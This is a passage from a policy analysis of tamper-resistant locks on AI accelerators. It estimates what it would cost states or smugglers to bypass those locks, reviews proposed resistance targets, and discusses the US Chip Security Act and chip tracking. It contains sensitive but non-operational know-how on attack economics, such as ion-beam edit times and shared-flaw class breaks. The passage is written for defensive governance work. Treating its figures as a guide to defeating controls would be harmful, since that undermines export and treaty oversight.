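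The biggest unknown is whether path B exists at all, which the table doesn't cover. With the original inputs and an F of $50 million, path B gains the holder $4.31 billion. It still gains $2.3 billion if F is $200 million, m is $5,000, the yield is 80% and a chip is worth only $37,500. After a two-year search and 50 days of work, path B gains about $1.5 billion at the original inputs, whereas path C gains nothing. Spending money to find out whether an attack like path B exists would therefore improve the estimate far more than refining path C's fixed cost. Path A is easier to settle, since the design documents show whether the chips share a secret.

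### Reporting the estimate

An estimate should state enough for someone else to disagree with a particular part of it. For a version of the accelerator in which every chip has its own secret, so that path A is closed, the report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A state that already holds the chips and doesn't care about detection |
| Goal | Run the fleet without licences, accepting that some chips will be ruined |
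| Number of chips | 100,000 |
| Cost if path B exists (50% chance) | $12 million to $550 million |
| Cost if only path C exists | $700 million to $6 billion |
| Time | Two to four years on path B; at least five on path C, even with 640 machines |
| Value of a chip at delivery | $37,500 to $180,000 |
| Left out | Theft of the signing key, bribery, factory backdoors |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if someone publishes a relevant attack or export rules change |

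Each cost range runs from the sum of all the low figures to the sum of all the high ones, so it is wider than necessary. An estimator could instead draw each input at random thousands of times and report the middle 80% of the results. The draws would have to account for links between inputs. For example, working slowly raises m but also raises the yield, and an attacker who buys machines pays more at the start but less per chip.

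Each input also needs a note on its evidence. The low end of path B's fixed cost is based on one attack on a small security chip, and the high end is a guess. The cost per chip on path C is based on the rents of general laboratories. The yields are guesses, and w is based on rents and reported smuggling prices. Nobody measured any of these by attacking a governed accelerator, and the report should say so to help readers judge how much to trust the range.

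The inputs go out of date at different rates, and the estimate is out of date as soon as one of them is. Here the first is w, because the B300's price rose by half in two months. Prices for locked chips also go out of date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses the H100's 2023 price to estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, and an error of $10,000 per chip would change that total by $40 billion.

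### Common errors

The easiest mistake to make is to quote the cost of breaking one chip, which greatly overstates the cost per chip of a large attack. On path C, breaking one chip costs just over $200 million. If the holder attacks 100,000 chips and 80,000 survive, the average cost is $27,500 per working chip, less than 1/7,000 of that amount.

Using the list price as the value is also a mistake, unless the attacker can buy at that price. An advertisement for a $3 million server is a poor measure of a large fleet's value too, because it doesn't show that anyone would buy 12,500 servers at that price.

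Estimators also mistakenly include the price of chips a state already has in the cost of breaking the tamper protection. This is dangerous because it makes the protection look more secure than it is.

A certificate can't replace an estimate of F or m. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that standards such as FIPS 140-3 were not designed with state attackers explicitly in scope.

The attacker's budget isn't the cost of the attack either. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a clandestine project with $1 billion and a target of at least 10,000 chips. At $45,000 each, 10,000 chips are worth $450 million, so a project that cared about profit would give up long before spending $1 billion. At the B300's price in late November, they would be worth $3.75 billion.

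Finally, averaging the costs of the two possible paths is misleading when an estimator is unsure which one exists. Even odds between $500 and $20,000 give an average of $10,250 per chip, which no attacker would pay. An attack would either cost $500 per chip and free nearly the whole fleet, or cost $20,000 per chip and may not be worth starting.

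## Setting a tamper-resistance target

An estimate that a chip costs $20,000 to unlock is useful to a regulator only if the regulator knows how high that cost needs to be. Researchers have proposed several targets since 2024. Some are far more ambitious than others, and most would be hard to check.

### Targets that researchers have proposed

The most demanding target is in the first flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). It requires "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated tampering, unless the attack leaves the chip permanently inoperable. Its rationale is that punishment may be pointless after an AI catastrophe, so every government must be confident that no other government is technically able to cheat. Nobody could confirm that a chip meets this target, because failed attacks would only make it more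 plausible that no viable bypass exists.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a softer target the same month in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Ideally, they would make circumvention infeasible, but they also describe a "somewhat easier goal" of making it too expensive per device to be worthwhile. They thought it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states likely could, and they asked only that circumvention cost most actors more than they would gain from it in most circumstances.

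They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that impromptu inspections made secret violations more costly even though verification was imperfect. The precedent is not very reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing the convention. The phrase "most actors" could also leave out the one state that a treaty is meant to constrain. But once a regulator specifies the attacker and the value of a chip, the target becomes the break-even test from the worked estimate, and a red team can measure part of that test.

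*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* sets a more specific target. The main attacker is a covert, non-state project with $1 billion, and the lock has to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The attacker's budget is therefore $100,000 a chip, which an estimator can compare with the cost of an attack. If each of a chip's 10,000 security blocks took ten minutes to edit, the machines would cost about $63,000 a chip, as calculated earlier, and the operators' wages another $208,000. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $2.7 billion, so the lock would meet the target. At one minute per edit, the total would be only $270 million, leaving almost three-quarters of the budget for finding the attack. The lock meets the target only if an edit takes at least about four minutes, not counting the cost of finding the attack or of any ruined chips.

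The paper's more ambitious version replaces the covert project with a state that attacks openly, may have helped make the chip, and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. The paper gives no budget for this attacker, so a target can't be calculated by dividing one.

Ansari proposes a different target, modelled on International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. A state should be unable to attack its own chips without leaving evidence that inspectors can find later, for example by cutting a chip open or spotting inconsistencies in a chip registry. This is easier to check than the cost of an attack, because a regulator could mix tampered and untouched chips and see whether inspectors can tell them apart. If inspectors caught all of 20 tampered chips, the regulator could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of chips tampered with using similar methods.

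O'Gara and colleagues suggest a standard similar to FIPS 140 levels 3 and 4, with additions for side channels and high-performance chips. A laboratory could test a chip against that standard, but a pass would not show how much it would cost to break the chip's protection. RAND's more cautious report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, as quoted by Ansari, calls for more research into keeping the mechanisms secure when an adversary possesses them, and notes that existing features do not protect the processor's operation from physical attack.

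Funding proposals are vaguer about resistance. An essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million and calls for "the highest security standards" and a design that is extremely difficult to compromise. Its only measurable goal is a technology readiness level of 5 to 6, on a nine-point scale of technological maturity. The goal in the flexHEG memo is level 7 or above. Neither is a resistance target, because a mature product can still be easy to break.

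### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

In the United States, the closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, which was close to passing in December 2026. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the bill, says its purpose is to require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines these broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanisms. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website gives periodic on-site audits as an example, so checking serial numbers in person might qualify as well as a sealed enclosure.

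The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, says the bill requires location verification and a study of further safeguards. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says the bill does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and accepts existing business practices as security mechanisms.

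The Senate then included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed the Act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill or released its text. The same day, an advocate of chip controls told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures had up to a 65% chance of passing (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

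Eastland expects the Act to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Neither the definition nor any of these reports specifies how hard the mechanism must be to defeat. The final text could set a resistance level, or Commerce could set one when it writes the standards. Testing would need more money than the bill seems to provide. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending of about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, less than half the cost of the red-team programme described earlier.

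An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. This only partly answers the objection, because tracking a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than tracking those of someone trying to deceive the software.

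Tracking also leaves a smuggled chip fully usable unless something switches it off. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers often import chips through a shell company that then disappears. Such a company can let its chips stop reporting because it has no future orders to lose. A legitimate cloud company that wants to keep buying chips would have to forge the reports. For a mechanism that only reports, the resistance target should therefore be the cost of forging convincing reports.

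### A target for the cost per chip

For a lock that stops the chip from working, the break-even formula gives a target directly. If the attack ruins no chips, which is the hardest case for the designer, the attacker loses money on every chip when

m > w − a

where m is the cost of attacking one chip, w is the value of an unrestricted chip and a is the price of a locked one. The table uses the prices from the worked estimate, where a is zero for a state that already holds its chips.

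| Chip | Value unlocked (w) | Minimum m against a smuggler | Minimum m against a state holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, base value | $45,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Running example, high value | $180,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 |
| B300, late 2025 | $71,000 | $8,500 | $71,000 |
| B300, late November 2026 | $375,000 | $306,000 | $375,000 |

When chips are not in short supply, a lock meant to stop smugglers can be much weaker than one meant to stop a state. In a shortage, the two need nearly the same strength, because the price of a locked chip becomes small compared with what it sells for unlocked. A designer who had aimed to stop smugglers in late 2025 would have needed 36 times as much resistance a year later.

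Designers also have to plan for what an attack will cost in the future. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in frontier development, and the attack may get cheaper in that time. If its cost halves every three years and the design is final two years before the first sale, protection that must cost an attacker $45,000 to defeat on the day of sale must cost about $71,000 to defeat when the design is finished. After the sale, the chip would normally lose value faster than the attack gets cheaper, so the target is hardest to meet on the day of sale.

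A red team can test a target for m on twenty chips, but a target for the cost of the first break is much harder to test. If that cost were the only protection for 100,000 chips worth $45,000 each, the first break would have to cost $4.5 billion, and no test programme could spend enough to confirm that.

### A target for delay

A state may be willing to lose money, so a designer could instead aim to make the attack too slow. It would be too lenient to require only that unlocking the whole fleet take longer than the chips' useful life. In the running example, with five years of service and a two-year search for the attack, that target would limit the state to fewer than 91 chips a day. At 90 a day, the state would still eventually unlock nearly every chip and get about 30% of the fleet's total working time.

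It would be better to limit the working time the state gains. Suppose the limit is 10%. If the state unlocks R chips a year at a steady rate after a search of T0 years, and the N chips last L years, the target is

R × (L − T0)² / 2 ≤ 0.1 × N × L

The left side is the number of unlocked chips multiplied by their average remaining life. For 100,000 chips that last five years, this gives:

| Search time | Most chips the state may unlock per day | Chips unlocked by the end |
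|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 20,000 |
| 2 years | 30 | 33,000 |
| 3 years | 68 | 50,000 |
| 4 years | 274 | 100,000 |

If the state had 1,000 focused ion beams, worth about $1 billion, and needed two years to find the attack, meeting this target would require each chip to occupy a machine for about 33 days. The embedded off-switch would meet that requirement if each edit took ten minutes, since the edits would take 69 days per chip, but not if each edit took one minute, since they would then take only seven days.

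No realistic limit on equipment would be enough against a cheap, repeatable fault such as path B. The protection would then depend entirely on how long attackers took to find the fault, which would have to be at least four and a half years. Nobody can certify that in advance, so a delay target also requires evidence that no such fault exists.

### Smugglers and states that abandon a treaty

For export control, a regulator could plan for a smuggler with 10,000 chips, since Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by Transformer, puts large smuggled shipments at that size. The target would be a minimum cost per chip to break the tamper protection, set well above current resale margins because those margins can rise quickly. The regulator could tolerate a few hundred chips getting through, since the controls would still restrict the rest.

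A treaty needs a stricter target because a state can prepare before it withdraws. It could use a handful of chips to search for an attack in secret, and leave the treaty only once it has a working procedure. The designer should therefore assume no search time after withdrawal, which lowers the limit in the delay table to 11 chips a day. With 1,000 machines, the off-switch would then need about 13 minutes per edit instead of about five.

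Even that might be too lenient if a small number of chips is dangerous. At 11 a day, the state in the earlier example could unlock the 5,000 chips for its weapons programme in about 15 months. The cost target would hardly help either, because the state valued those chips at about $1 million each. A treaty meant to prevent such a programme would need to specify a number of chips rather than a percentage of the fleet.

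While the state is still trying to hide its tampering, inspection can greatly reduce the resistance needed. In the earlier example, checking 100 random chips out of 100,000 gave a 63% chance of catching a holder who had tampered with 1,000. If those 1,000 chips are worth $45 million to the holder, a penalty of more than about $71 million would make the attack lose money on average, even if unlocking them cost nothing. The enclosure then only has to show that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they think tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed would be difficult. Informants could further raise the chance of detection, and a bill described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected. However, neither inspections nor informants make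 the chips harder to unlock once the state has openly withdrawn.

### Whether a state can be the design attacker

Some evidence suggests that no affordable design will withstand attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne already doubt the best enclosures on sale, and a governed accelerator's enclosure would have to match those while removing far more heat. The budget for it would also be small. They roughly guess that an extra cost becomes significant at 1–2% in ordinary use, at 5% ($1,500 on a $30,000 chip) if regulations require it, and at 20% with high-level support.

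Others argue that a lock can be useful without being unbreakable. In most computer security, the defender has to stop every attack because the attacker needs only one success. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that chip locks can reverse this, because the attacker has to get past thousands of blocks on each chip without damaging it. Ansari thinks that attacks on individual chips do not scale, even for states. O'Gara and colleagues point out that attackers have to start again if each new chip generation fixes the flaws of the last, and that varied designs limit how many chips one break works on.

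On these figures, $1,500 of protection would have to impose at least $45,000 of work on the attacker, or 30 times its own cost. That is plausible if every chip needs weeks of delicate editing, but not if the state finds a flaw that all the chips share, because repeating the attack might then cost almost nothing. The case for relying on delay and expense therefore depends on ruling out such class breaks, which is where certification has its worst record.

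The disagreement is partly about what the lock is for. The flexHEG memo addresses violations so harmful that even one is too many, and for those, raising the cost is not enough. If the aim is to stop a state from quickly gaining the use of 100,000 accelerators, a lock that limits it to 11 a day would be valuable. A regulator can therefore reasonably design against a state attacker when the target is cost per chip or speed, but should assume that the state will eventually unlock at least one chip. The delay is also much more useful if other governments have decided beforehand how they would respond to a withdrawal.
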